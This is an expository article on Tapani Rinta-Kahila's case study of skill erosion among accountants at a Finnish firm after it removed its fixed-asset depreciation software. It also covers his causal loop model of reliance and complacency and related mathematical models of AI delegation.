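# Tapani Rinta-Kahila's research on skill erosion from cognitive automation

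## The researcher, the question and the accounting task

Skill erosion is the loss of the knowledge or ability to do a task, or the failure to develop it, because a technology does the task. Pilots who fly mostly on autopilot may struggle when they have to fly manually, and drivers who follow satellite navigation may get lost when the signal drops. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have asked whether the same happens in office work, where software now does part of the job of auditors, lenders and tax accountants. One of the few detailed studies from inside a company is by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, and his co-authors. They studied an accounting firm whose staff could no longer do one of their tasks after the firm removed the software that had been doing it.

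Rinta-Kahila received his doctorate from Aalto University in Finland in 2018. His dissertation was about decommissioning organisational information systems, according to the University of Queensland's profile *Dr Tapani Rinta-Kahila*, so he came to automation partly by asking what happens when a company switches a system off. He then worked at the University of Queensland in Australia. Hanken School of Economics now employs him as an associate professor in information systems science, and he is also an Academy Research Fellow there, according to its profile *Tapani Rinta-Kahila*. He took up the post on 1 April 2026, as Günsberg reports in *New research project explores how government AI can go wrong*, and he also holds an Australian Research Council fellowship at Queensland. His other work includes a 2021 study of Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts automatically.

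Rinta-Kahila has published only a few works on skill erosion. The first, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), is a paper he wrote with Esko Penttinen, Antti Salovaara and Wael Soliman for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. Joona Ruissalo joined them for the main work, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), published in the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*. It covers the same firm, with more interviews and a model of how the skill loss happens. *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation* (2026), a teaching case he wrote with Ruissalo and others, widens the discussion from simple rule-based programs to machine learning and large language models.

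The Australian fellowship funds a further project, which the University of Queensland describes in *Maintaining Human Expertise in an AI-driven World* and dates 2024 to 2028. The researchers plan to use case studies and action design research, in which they build a remedy with an organisation and try it out there. The university expects the project to produce a new theory of skill erosion and guidelines for managers, but reports no findings so far. It also lists no journal article on skill erosion among Rinta-Kahila's publications after 2023, and for now the field evidence comes from one firm.

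### What counts as skill erosion

Researchers on expertise commonly divide skill into two kinds of knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowing what something is, and it includes definitions, rules and examples. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, which people often cannot put into words. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues gave an example from accounting in 2018. An accountant with declarative knowledge knows what it means to write off a fixed asset and why companies do so, while an accountant with procedural knowledge can carry out the write-off.

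Skill erosion is a decline in either kind or both. The 2023 article adds a less obvious case, in which relevant knowledge never develops. Someone who joins a department after the software arrives has nothing to forget, but the employer still lacks the knowledge. The task can also change, so an accountant who knew the tax rules perfectly ten years ago and has learned nothing since falls behind without forgetting anything.

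In 2018 the team called this "deskilling". By 2023 they preferred "skill erosion", because scholars of work since Harry Braverman (1974) have also used "deskilling" for a deliberate managerial strategy of redesigning work so that cheaper, less skilled people can do it, to gain control and savings. Managers at AccComp, the team's pseudonym for the accounting firm, had no such plan. The accountants kept their jobs and legal duties but came to know less about one part of them. The difference affects the remedy, because someone has to notice an unintended loss before it can be addressed, while a dispute over a deliberate strategy is about pay and control. A manager who foresees the loss and accepts it for the savings falls somewhere between these two cases.

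Many skills can be lost without harm. Typing displaced cursive handwriting and automatic gearboxes displaced manual ones, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues consider such losses an inherent downside of using technology. Maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that could go into learning a useful one. Skill loss becomes a problem when people remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in if the automation fails. Accountants are a clear example, because a serious error in a tax report can lead to higher taxes for the company and, in extreme cases, a prison sentence for the accountant.

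It is harder to tell in advance which skills are obsolete. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, an article for general readers, Rinta-Kahila (2024) wrote that there is no universal answer because professional skills vary with the period, the industry and the jurisdiction. Penttinen admitted to Athow (2025), in an interview for *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*, that the team struggles with the question. He said that a skill that looks redundant today may turn out to matter, and he advised companies to work through scenarios, such as how likely a tool they depend on is to become unavailable. Judging whether erosion is harmful therefore requires a forecast. If AccComp had kept its software permanently, much of what its accountants forgot might have seemed obsolete, though they would still have been responsible for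 the reports.

Cognitive automation is software that takes over knowledge work. Some researchers reserve the term for systems that learn from data, but the 2023 article also includes programs that follow fixed rules. The software at AccComp was one of these, and Rinta-Kahila told general readers that it used no machine learning. The broad definition is reasonable, since an accountant can hand over a calculation to either kind of program. But it covers both a depreciation program and a language model, and grouping them together doesn't show that they affect people's skills in the same way.

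### What earlier studies had found

The main theory on the subject came from accounting research. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) recall that it grew from concern about the unintended consequences of knowledge-based systems. It concerns intelligent decision aids, software that guides a professional through a judgement, such as how risky an audit client is. Professionals rely on these aids most when the task is complex, when they know the system well, and when it seems to fit their own way of thinking about the problem.

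TheorizeIt, an online reference for information systems theories, reproduces the theory's two propositions about long-term effects. The first is that the longer auditors keep using an aid, the more their own abilities in that domain decline, because the aid takes over the detailed work through which people build and maintain expertise. The second is that when a whole field uses such aids widely and for a long time, knowledge in the field grows more slowly. This second claim is much broader, and no study of a single firm could settle it.

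Studies of auditors that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reviewed in 2018 gave the first proposition some support. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) found a decline in declarative knowledge among long-term users of audit support systems, and Axelsen (2012) reported qualitative evidence of a decline in procedural knowledge. McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) saw signs of a similar effect after only a short time among users of knowledge management systems, which store know-how for staff to look up.

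However, El Sayed (2006) found no deskilling among employees who used an enterprise resource planning system, software that runs a company's accounts, purchasing and stock. Orellana (2015) found "reskilling" where software was heavily involved in a task. Workers knew less about the task, but their greater knowledge of the software made up for it. Schuppan (2014) found that jobs in government offices that had moved their services online came to require more technical competence and, to his surprise, more social skill.

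These results conflict less than they first appear to. Orellana's workers did lose knowledge of the task, and their knowledge of the system makes up for it only while the system runs. Schuppan studied what the jobs demanded, not what the staff could still do unaided. Only El Sayed's study is a plain contradiction.

The 2018 paper offers several explanations for the disagreement. The studies covered different tasks and different degrees of automation, from programs that advise to programs that run the whole process. A distinction Shoshana Zuboff drew in the 1980s may also help explain it. Some software only automates work, while other software also "informates", meaning it gives people information about the process that they can learn from, and knowledge should decline more with the first kind. The team itself suggested that erosion can be latent. While the software works, neither the workers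 nor their managers have reason to notice that a skill has been lost. This is plausible, but anyone could use it to dismiss a study that found no loss. It can be tested only by taking the software away and seeing what people can do without it.

Hardly anyone had done that in a working company. Researchers cannot observe a skill directly, its decline takes years, and firms are reluctant to tell outsiders that their experts have lost their expertise. Earlier studies had mostly tested the one-way effects of a few factors, such as task complexity or the user's familiarity with the aid, on an outcome. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues thought that this left out most of what matters in an organisation, including its policies and, above all, how causes and effects influence each other over time. Sutton and colleagues had complained in 2018 that researchers understood little about how technology dominance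 takes hold. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2023), published in the same year as the AccComp article, was their theoretical answer to how, why and when the effects occur. The AccComp team addressed the same gap with a case study, asking how the use of cognitive automation contributes to the erosion of knowledge workers' skills and how that erosion might affect the organisation.

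### Fixed-asset accounting

The task is accounting for fixed assets, which are things a company buys to use for years, such as machines, buildings or software. The company normally spreads the price over the years of use, and each year's share is called depreciation. In Finland, where AccComp operates, a company calculates depreciation twice, once for its own accounts, under a plan based on how long the asset will be useful, and once for tax, where the law caps the yearly deduction.

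Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and plans to write it off evenly over ten years, at €10,000 a year. For tax, it may deduct up to 25% of the remaining value each year. If it claims the maximum, it deducts €25,000 in the first year, which is €15,000 more than planned. In the second year, the remaining value is €75,000 and the deduction is €18,750, which is €8,750 more than planned and brings the accumulated gap to €23,750. The following figures, rounded to the nearest euro, assume that the company has no other machines and always claims the maximum.

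| Year | Planned depreciation | Maximum tax depreciation | Value left for tax | Accumulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €25,000 | €75,000 | €15,000 |
| 2 | €10,000 | €18,750 | €56,250 | €23,750 |
| 3 | €10,000 | €14,063 | €42,188 | €27,813 |
| 4 | €10,000 | €10,547 | €31,641 | €28,359 |
| 5 | €10,000 | €7,910 | €23,730 | €26,270 |
| 10 | €10,000 | €1,877 | €5,631 | −€5,631 |

The gap shrinks from the fifth year, because the annual tax deduction has fallen below the planned €10,000. By the end of the tenth year the gap has changed sign. The company has written off the whole machine under its plan but could deduct only about €94,400 for tax, leaving about €5,600 that it cannot yet deduct.

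The Finnish Tax Administration's guidance *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation* supports this treatment. A company may claim any amount up to the 25% ceiling. To claim more than its plan, it must keep a "depreciation difference" account and enter each increase there as an expense, so the first year's €15,000 is recorded in the books. Depreciation above the tax ceiling goes "on a shelf", in the administration's phrase, and the company can deduct it in a later year when its accounts show less depreciation than the law allows. The administration's Form 62 (2026) has separate lines for tax depreciation, planned depreciation and each rise or fall in the difference. Its Form 12A, *Specification of unused tax depreciation*, covers the shelved depreciation.

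The task is harder than the single-machine example suggests, because real companies own more than one machine. For tax, all of a company's machinery forms a single pool. In the guidance's example, a company starts 2025 with €6,000 of remaining value, buys more machines for €4,000, and applies the percentage to €10,000. The plan in the accounts, however, depends on how long each asset will last, so one calculation covers the whole pool and the other is done asset by asset. Buildings have different ceilings, 7% for a shop or factory and 4% for an office. The rules also change. Companies could deduct up to 50% for new machines that went into service from 2020 to 2025, which would have made the first-year gap in the single-machine example €40,000 instead of €15,000.

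The arithmetic is simple, but it takes skill to carry it forward across hundreds of assets, decide how much to claim, and find the source of a mismatch between the accounts and the tax reports. Finnish law and the tax office regulate how the two must match, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that they give little practical advice on how to make them match, and a mismatch that has built up over several years is hard to trace. Anyone can look up the 25% ceiling, which is declarative knowledge, but the rest is largely procedural, and accountants learn it by doing it. A director at the national association of accounting firms told the team that in principle every accountant should be able to manage depreciation. Some companies still do the work by hand, but vendors offer software for those with many assets. It calculates both sets of figures from the prices and depreciation methods and fills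 in the tax forms, so accountants who use it no longer get the practice.

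## What interviews at the accounting firm found

In November 2016 the researchers interviewed 13 accountants and managers at AccComp about automation in general, without having set out to study skill erosion. They asked what a working day looked like, which tasks people enjoyed and what they thought of accounting software. One informant mentioned in passing that the firm had removed an automated system and that the accountants had turned out to lack the skills to do its work themselves, Penttinen told Athow. In that first round, three experienced accountants said that they now struggled with fixed-asset accounting, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2023.

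The researchers found the problem by accident, so they cannot have picked the firm to suit a theory. They probably would not have written about it, though, if its staff had coped well. The case can show that skill erosion happens in an office, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews. After the first 13, the researchers interviewed two managers at FAMComp, the company that sells FAMSyst, and, in March and April 2017, three people who had used both the old system and the new one. AccComp's management could name only two such people, both accountants, who led the team to the third, their superior. For the 2023 article, the team added interviews with the head of the accounting centre and the director at the national association, and five more with AccComp staff in 2020. This brought the total to 25 interviews with 16 people, lasting 1,490 minutes. Four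 of the 16, called Sue, Amy, Mary and John in the article, gave 12 of the interviews, which made up half of the total time. The interview lengths suggest that Sue, Amy and John are the three people in the 2018 paper who had used both systems.

### The years with FAMSyst

AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with very large fixed-asset holdings. Until 2008, its accountants handled these assets in a customised module of the firm's general business software. The module did not meet Finnish requirements, so they still did much of the work by hand. When AccComp changed its accounting system that year, it bought FAMSyst to go with it. John, a team leader who had just joined the firm and knew fixed-asset accounting well, ran the project. He recalled that the team was excited to find a system that would free up time for other things.

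FAMSyst calculated both kinds of depreciation, recorded the difference between them, and filled in the tax forms. FAMComp updated FAMSyst whenever the law changed. If the tax office was likely to query an unusual item, the output already contained an answer, and Mary told the researchers that she simply copied it into her reply.

The accountants had good reasons to trust the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues listed several in 2018: the vendor offered help with both the program and the accounting, it kept correcting the program, and neither auditors nor the tax office complained about the reports. Before FAMSyst, the accountants routinely had to correspond with the tax authorities about errors and unclear entries, but this correspondence almost stopped after the software was introduced. Users could press F1 to see how the program handled a step, but they rarely did. Amy often stopped listening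 during internal training because she felt the software had already taken care of whatever the trainer was explaining.

Managers did try to preserve the knowledge by appointing one accountant as the "key user" of FAMSyst, who attended outside courses and taught the others what had changed. The firm encouraged the others to attend outside courses too but did not require it, and nobody assessed what they knew. John said that managers had not recognised the risk of skill erosion at the time. However, the team's interview themes include people raising the possibility but not acting on it, so someone may have foreseen it.

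Skill erosion at AccComp stayed hidden because all the visible signs were good, with fewer errors in the reports and more time for the accountants. The 2018 paper compares this with research by Stone (2007) on farmers whose skills declined unnoticed as they adopted new technology. Like farmers, accountants have many tasks, some of which they rarely do. An accountant can forget how to do one of these, such as scrapping an asset, without any effect on an ordinary working day.

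### The removal

In 2015, AccComp's upper management decided to put all accounting on a single system, ConsoSyst, to make the firm's IT more uniform. ConsoSyst had no specific function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in Excel. Managers did not fully know how much of the work FAMSyst had been doing. Rinta-Kahila explained in Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* that they expected a fixed-asset accountant to be able to do the task without it.

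The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system but got little of what they wanted, partly because nobody took up their requests and partly because they could not say what they needed. Sue recalled that the people preparing the change had left out the function that allocated the depreciation differences, calling it a "luxury feature". The key user disliked the decision to drop FAMSyst and left the firm soon afterwards.

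With that function gone, nobody recorded the gap between planned and tax depreciation, and the clients' balance sheets stopped matching. Amy said the accountants had not known that FAMSyst recorded this gap, or even that someone had to do it. Clients and the tax agency began to ask questions. According to Donna, another accountant, one client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures. AccComp then hired consultants from FAMComp, the vendor it had just dropped, who reconstructed the missing differences in an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. Donna believed AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions.

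Carol, who headed the accounting centre and knew fixed-asset accounting very well, was surprised by how little her staff understood. When she asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. The 2023 article describes the organisation as a whole as unable to do the task without the software. That is slightly too strong, given what Carol knew, but her knowledge did not prevent the errors.

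The published accounts differ on some dates and events. In 2018 the team wrote that AccComp had used the software for over a decade, with a timeline starting in 2005. The 2023 article gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. The later dates are probably better, because the team questioned John and others closely about the purchase in 2020. The 2018 paper is also unclear about how long the missing entries went unnoticed, giving several months, a year and two years within a few lines. In that paper the accountants notice the mismatch, but in the 2023 article clients and the tax agency raise it. The outline of the story is the same in both, but the differences make the case a poor guide to how quickly skills erode. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely when the loss happened.

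### Relearning the task

The accountants could still open old client records in an offline version of FAMSyst, and they started by extracting its reports into Excel to work out how it had calculated the figures. This reverse-engineering solved some of the simpler cases. They also read the FAMSyst manual, the regulations and the accounting literature, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the tax law.

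The firm organised workshops around example cases and sent accountants to Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time managers made attendance mandatory. The accountants wrote manuals so that newcomers would not depend on one person's memory. Carol also changed the role of team leaders, who had been telling people what was right and wrong. She wanted team members to have the knowledge themselves and to turn to their leader only as a last resort.

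By mid-2017 skills were clearly improving, according to the 2023 article. Mary said the process had become clearer and she no longer had to check the instructions all the time. The researchers relied on what people told them as evidence of both the loss and the recovery, and did not test anyone.

Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations*, add that each accountant had to learn the basics from scratch. AccComp built more automation into ConsoSyst only after this relearning, and limited the new automation to repetitive routine work so that the accountants would stay in control of the task.

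The accountants wanted the old functions back and pleaded with managers to build them into ConsoSyst, but the managers thought the accountants should hold the knowledge themselves rather than leave it in an IT system. Sue had previously done mostly basic accounting, with some fixed-asset work. After the change, fixed assets took up most of her time, and she disliked it. The 2018 paper calls the accountants' position "reverse-luddism" because they wanted automation that management had taken away.

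John was frustrated that the firm had removed FAMSyst without an equivalent replacement, and he pointed out that margins in outsourced accounting are too thin for so much manual work. But he also called the episode a good return to the roots, because an accountant without the know-how would not notice if the software got a number wrong. According to Rinta-Kahila, he still considered the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. His view is reasonable, because FAMSyst produced better reports for seven years than the accountants had produced by hand, and the firm could have kept it and also trained its staff properly.

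### Losing a skill and never learning it

At most some of AccComp's accountants once knew the task and forgot it, although the term "skill erosion" suggests that they all did. The table lists the six interviewees with fixed-asset duties. Their years of service are consistent with the rest of the account if counted back from the first interviews in 2016.

| Person | Role | Years at AccComp | Background in the task |
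|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | Fixed-asset accountant | 15 | Extensive experience, at the firm before FAMSyst |
| John | Team leader, fixed-asset accountant | 9 | Knew the task well when he joined |
| Amy | Fixed-asset accountant | 8 | Had not done the task before FAMSyst |
| Mary | Accountant, some fixed-asset duties | 5 | Joined around or after the arrival of FAMSyst |
| Betty | Accountant, some fixed-asset duties | 2 | Joined when FAMSyst had been in use for years |
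| Donna | Accountant, some fixed-asset duties | 1 | Joined around the time of the removal |

Only Sue and John clearly had the skill before the software came. According to the 2018 paper, Amy did not, and the software affected her differently from Sue. Amy and Mary became experienced in standard cases while using FAMSyst, but they had little reason to learn the finer points, although they were legally responsible for many clients' records.

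Forgetting a skill and never learning it both count as skill erosion, but preventing each requires a different approach. Sue needed to refresh and update a skill she had once known, while Amy needed someone to teach her. The need for teaching grows as people who have the skill leave and their successors learn only the software.

Amy, who had never done the task by hand, said the accountants did not even know that someone had to record the differences. Her remark is the most striking evidence of ignorance in the study, but it is evidence of a skill that never developed rather than one that was lost. The evidence for loss is weaker. Sue said she felt uncertain about how to carry out the task, and John said the team's skills had eroded.

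### Other explanations

The researchers inferred the loss of skill from people's memories and from the errors that followed FAMSyst's removal. Nobody measured the accountants' skills before the software was introduced, when it was removed or after the retraining, and the researchers had no comparison firm that had kept it.

The errors are the strongest part of this evidence because they do not depend on how the accountants judged their own skills. But the researchers learned of them second-hand. They interviewed no clients or tax officials, customer confidentiality limited FAMComp to general comments, and the 11 documents they collected came from company websites. The errors alone also cannot prove a decline, since the accountants' reports had often contained errors before 2008.

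The missing function in ConsoSyst explains why the entries stopped and why the work took so much longer. Both would have happened with highly skilled accountants too. But it does not explain why specialists in fixed assets failed to notice for months that a required entry was missing, or why they could not name the function when the firm was choosing the new system. The work also became easier as people learned, before AccComp added more automation. This suggests missing knowledge was part of the problem, although it cannot show whether the accountants had once had that knowledge.

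After the key user resigned, the others had nobody to ask. Had this person stayed, the firm might have corrected the entries early, and the researchers might never have heard about them. But the resignation did so much damage only because the rest of the team did not know enough, so it explains the severity of the disruption better than it explains the gap in knowledge. The researchers did not interview the key user, who had watched colleagues' knowledge more closely than anyone but left before the interviews began.

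The 2020 interviews also relied on people's memory of a purchase made 12 years earlier, and some of the questions were leading. For example, the researchers asked why FAMSyst had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases. They had been more careful in 2017, when they avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the informant used it first. The accountants had also described their difficulties in 2016, before the researchers had any theory about them.

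Rinta-Kahila and colleagues concede that only four of their informants had experienced the erosion first-hand. They reply that they interviewed these four repeatedly, confronted them with inconsistencies in their earlier accounts, and found that the four agreed with one another and with the rest of the staff. Agreement among colleagues who went through the same crisis is weak evidence by itself, but it counts for more here because people with different interests all said that the knowledge was missing. The accountants wanted the software back and had a reason to stress how hard the work was without it, while Carol thought that they should have been able to do it anyway.

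There is little doubt that after the removal the department could not do the task reliably without outside help, or that years of using FAMSyst had given its staff little reason to learn or practise it. Sue and John had probably lost skills they once had, but the evidence for this is their own word. How much they lost, and whether they would have kept it under a different policy, is unknown.

In 2018 the team suggested comparing similar firms that had all used the same software, some of which had since dropped it. This would help separate the software's effect from the circumstances of one badly planned replacement, but the researchers would have to ask accountants at the firms that kept the software to do the task by hand. In 2023 the team suggested surveying the same workers repeatedly, while warning that the skills a task requires also change over time. To tell whether people had forgotten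 a skill or never learned it, the researchers would also need to test them before the software arrived.

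## How reliance and complacency feed each other

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argued in 2023 that relying on the software made AccComp's accountants and their managers complacent, and that the resulting loss of skill made the department more dependent on the software. This was their explanation for why the accountants ended up unable to do the task despite the training on offer and the key user's efforts. They reached it using system dynamics, a method for studying how causes affect one another in loops and with delays. Researchers originally used the method for mathematical simulations, but many management scholars, including the AccComp team, now use it to turn interview findings into diagrams.

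### Shifting the burden

The team started from "shifting the burden", a pattern the management writer Peter Senge describes in *The Fifth Discipline*. In this pattern, a problem has a quick remedy that relieves the symptom and a slower one that deals with the cause. The quick remedy removes the pressure to use the slower one, and its side effects make the slower one harder to use. For example, someone who is always tired can drink coffee, or sleep better and exercise. Coffee works almost at once, so the person puts off the harder changes and comes to depend on it. Senge did not think quick remedies were bad in themselves, and moderate coffee drinking is fine for someone who also exercises enough.

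*Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, from The Systems Thinker, gives an example closer to office work. A branch of an insurance company sends its most complicated claims to experts at head office, because these claims are too rare to justify experts in every branch. Adjusters who want to work on difficult claims move to head office or to another company. The branch struggles to replace them, so it sends more and more claims to head office. Each decision makes financial sense, but the branch steadily loses the ability to manage without head office.

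In the AccComp model, the problem is the burden of the task, meaning its time, complexity and uncertainty. Relying on the software is the quick remedy, and the slower one is "mindful conduction", the team's term for doing or supervising the task attentively and becoming good at it.

### What mindful conduction involves

The team identified three facets of mindful conduction in the interviews. Activity awareness means following the steps of the task, either by doing them or by watching how the software does them, and it mainly maintains procedural knowledge. Sue said she could trust FAMSyst to get things right even when she did not understand everything it did. Competence maintenance means keeping up with the rules and professional guidelines, which is mostly declarative knowledge. Mary felt less need to know the tax law because the software covered almost every alternative in it. Output assessment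 means checking the result before sending it out. One accountant admitted to checking FAMSyst's reports only roughly and mostly trusting that they were correct.

FAMSyst took over work in all three areas, but it also gave its users ways to stay informed.

| Facet | What FAMSyst and its vendor took over | What they offered users |
|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness | Calculating and allocating depreciation, producing reports | A display of the processing steps, and Excel extracts showing the calculation behind a figure |
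| Competence maintenance | Updating the program when the law changed | Notices of changes, an up-to-date manual and training |
| Output assessment | Producing reports that met the standards and matched the tax forms | Statements explaining items that the tax office might query |

People can rely on software and still be mindful. Reliance is how much of the task they hand over, while mindfulness is how much attention they pay to it. An accountant can leave every calculation to the program and still study how it arrived at the figures, or do everything by hand without thinking. If the two were opposites, the claim that reliance reduces mindfulness would be true by definition. AccComp's key user, who worked with FAMSyst and also attended outside courses, was probably both reliant and mindful.

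### The four loops

A causal loop diagram connects variables with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that an increase in one variable makes the next one higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that it makes the next one lower. Each minus sign in a loop reverses the change, so an increase returns as a decrease if the number of minus signs is odd (a balancing loop) and as a further increase if it is even (a reinforcing loop).

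The mindfulness loop (B1) begins with the burden of the task. People have to pay attention to get a difficult task right. Paying attention builds their skill, and greater skill makes the task less of a burden. Only the last of these links is negative, so the loop is balancing. It works slowly because learning takes time.

In the reliance loop (B2), a heavy burden leads people to hand work to the software, which lowers the burden. This loop also has one negative link, but the relief is immediate. That relief weakens the mindfulness loop, because people who no longer feel the burden have less reason to pay attention.

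In the individual skill-erosion loop (R1), people who rely on the software enjoy its benefits and see no problems, so they become complacent and assume that all is well. Sue told the researchers that "there was no danger", because FAMSyst worked. Complacent people are less mindful, so they forget what they knew or fail to learn new things. With less skill, they find the task more of a burden and have more reason to rely on the software.

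Managers go through a similar process in the organisational skill-erosion loop (R2). Reliance on the software frees staff for other work, which improves the organisation's performance. Managers see good results and no harm, so they become complacent about knowledge and do less to enforce training or other ways of maintaining skills. Their staff then become less mindful, and the loop continues as it does for individuals. In his article for general readers, Rinta-Kahila linked this to annual and quarterly targets, which favour short-term improvements. At AccComp, he wrote, efficiency gains overshadowed abstract concerns about expertise.

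| Loop | Links and their signs | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness (B1) | Burden → (+) mindful conduction → (+) skill → (−) burden | 1 | Balancing |
| Reliance (B2) | Burden → (+) reliance → (−) burden | 1 | Balancing |
| Individual skill erosion (R1) | Reliance → (+) individual complacency → (−) mindful conduction → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) reliance | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Organisational skill erosion (R2) | Reliance → (+) performance → (+) organisational complacency → (−) enforcement of skill maintenance → (+) mindful conduction → (+) skill → (−) burden → (+) reliance | 2 | Reinforcing |

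The interviews support the early links in the individual loop better than the last ones. According to the loop, the accountants' burden should have grown as their skills declined, pushing them to rely on the software even more. But they felt hardly any burden while FAMSyst was running. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain that the task was becoming harder for anyone who might later need to understand it, but that this stayed hidden until the software was removed. "Burden" therefore means the work people feel in the reliance loop, but in the individual loop it partly means the difficulty they would face without the software. The return to reliance was plainly visible only after the removal, when the struggling accountants asked for the automation back. It may also have happened earlier in a small way, since one theme in the interviews was that outputs are difficult to assess without understanding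 the process, and accountants who find checking difficult will probably do less of it.

The organisational loop has weaker support. AccComp's training rules were lax while it used FAMSyst, but the article does not show that they had been stricter before and loosened as results improved. The definitions also overlap. The team defined organisational complacency as inattention to long-term risks and a resulting lack of policies to preserve skills, so part of complacency's effect on enforcement is built into the definition. They also counted inattention during training as individual complacency, although it is also a lapse in competence maintenance.

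### Reliability, explanations and outside pressures

Several factors outside the loops affect how strongly each one operates. Frequent changes in the law and customers with large, complicated holdings increase the burden, which gives people more reason both to learn and to automate. Reliable software that can handle complex cases tips them towards automating, while professional norms press organisations to maintain skills. The team's examples were hospitals, which society expects to stay competent, and armed forces, which continually test and retrain their members. They did not find such pressure outweighing complacency at AccComp, so this part of the model is a suggestion from other fields.

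The model implies that a more reliable system erodes skill more, other things being equal. FAMSyst made so few errors that AccComp's accountants had little reason to check the reports or ask how it worked. As Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) recall in *Managing the Human Fallback*, Bainbridge had already argued in 1983 that more reliable systems leave their operators less able to step in when something fails. The AccComp researchers did not have a less reliable system to compare with FAMSyst, so their case illustrates the effect without measuring it. Greater erosion does not necessarily mean greater harm, because people need their own skills less often when the system rarely fails.

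A mathematical model by Singh and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that the relationship is so simple. In the model, a firm decides how much to involve a worker in a task that an AI system usually does better. Involvement lowers output now but builds skill for later. It can be highest when the system is moderately reliable, because a system that never fails gives the worker no failures to prepare for, and one that often fails is hardly worth using. The model separates reliability from capability, which is how good the system's work is when it functions. If workers can easily change employers, a more capable system may lead the firm to involve them more, because jobs that build skills attract staff. The model assumes that managers foresee the loss of skill and plan for it, which AccComp's managers did not.

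Explanation features have two opposite effects in the AccComp model. They can show users how the software does the task, which increases mindful conduction and skill. They can also reassure users that an explanation is available if needed, which increases reliance and, through complacency, reduces skill. FAMSyst's explanations seem mostly to have reassured people. Sue found them clear and logical, but the accountants seldom consulted them. Users could even rely on the statements meant to help them understand a query from the tax office instead of understanding it themselves, as Mary did when she copied replies.

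The diagram cannot show which effect will be stronger, and removing explanations is not an obvious solution. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research by Lebovitz and others (2022) in which professionals who got no explanation from an AI system overrode it, so the organisation gained nothing from it. It probably matters more whether people have to use the explanation. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, cite experiments in which explanations helped people learn when they had to reach their own decision. Recommendations improved their immediate decisions but did not improve learning as much.

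### The check with practitioners

The team presented the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies. The researchers met two senior accountants for an hour in November 2022, and a head of development and a business development expert for an hour and a half in January 2023. The participants had experience with similar automation and were interested in skill erosion. The researchers sent them a three-page summary in advance, then built up the full diagram on slides.

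The researchers asked whether the model was easy to understand, addressed a real problem, and gave the participants new insights into their work. All four considered skill erosion a real and timely problem. The head of development called the model "illuminating", and the business development expert said it was a reminder that people who use a technology well may still stop learning. They also said that the diagram would have been hard to follow without the written explanations.

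Rinta-Kahila and colleagues took these responses as further evidence that the model was valid, but the responses mainly show that people in the trade found it clear and useful. The researchers came closest to asking whether the model was true when they asked whether it gave a comprehensive picture of how skill erosion occurs. The answers were opinions from people who were already interested in the subject and had just heard the researchers' explanation. Nobody measured reliance, complacency or skill at either company.

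### What the diagram leaves out

The model has no equations, and its diagram doesn't show how strong each link is. It also has no threshold beyond which skill starts to fall, so it cannot predict when erosion will begin. The team fitted the model to the one firm it explains. They drew several alternative diagrams and looked for interview evidence against their ideas, but the model still needs testing at other firms.

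Skill is hard to represent in the diagram because it accumulates. Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, points out that a plus sign leading to an accumulation means "adds to", not that the two variables rise and fall together. An accountant who halves their practice time may still improve, only more slowly. Skill falls only when forgetting outpaces learning, and the diagram has no link for forgetting. It therefore uses the same arrow for the skill that Sue lost and the skill that Amy never fully developed. People are also poor at working out such processes by eye. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, reports that graduate students at an elite business school averaged only 46% when asked to work out the water level in a bathtub from graphs of the inflow and outflow.

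Huang and Vishnoi (2026) later wrote similar ideas as equations in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. In their model, *s* is a person's skill and *p* is the share of tasks the person delegates to an AI system, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *a* is the system's skill, *f* is the strength of forgetting, and *k* is how quickly people change their habits.

Rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *f* × *p* × *s*]

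Rate of change of *p* = *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, people learn by doing tasks themselves and forget by delegating them. In the second, they delegate more when they make larger errors than the system and less when they make smaller ones. The factors *s*(1 − *s*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep *s* and *p* between 0 and 1.

These equations lead to one of two outcomes, full skill without delegation or full delegation without skill. Suppose *f* is 2 and the person and the system both start with a skill of 0.5. The person's skill eventually rises to the maximum if they begin by delegating less than a third of the tasks, and disappears if they begin by delegating more. With a system at 0.8, the threshold for the same person falls to one ninth or less. Huang and Vishnoi also show that delegation can improve results at first and still leave the person worse off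 in the long run than someone who never used AI. The researchers have not calibrated the model to human data, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real people.

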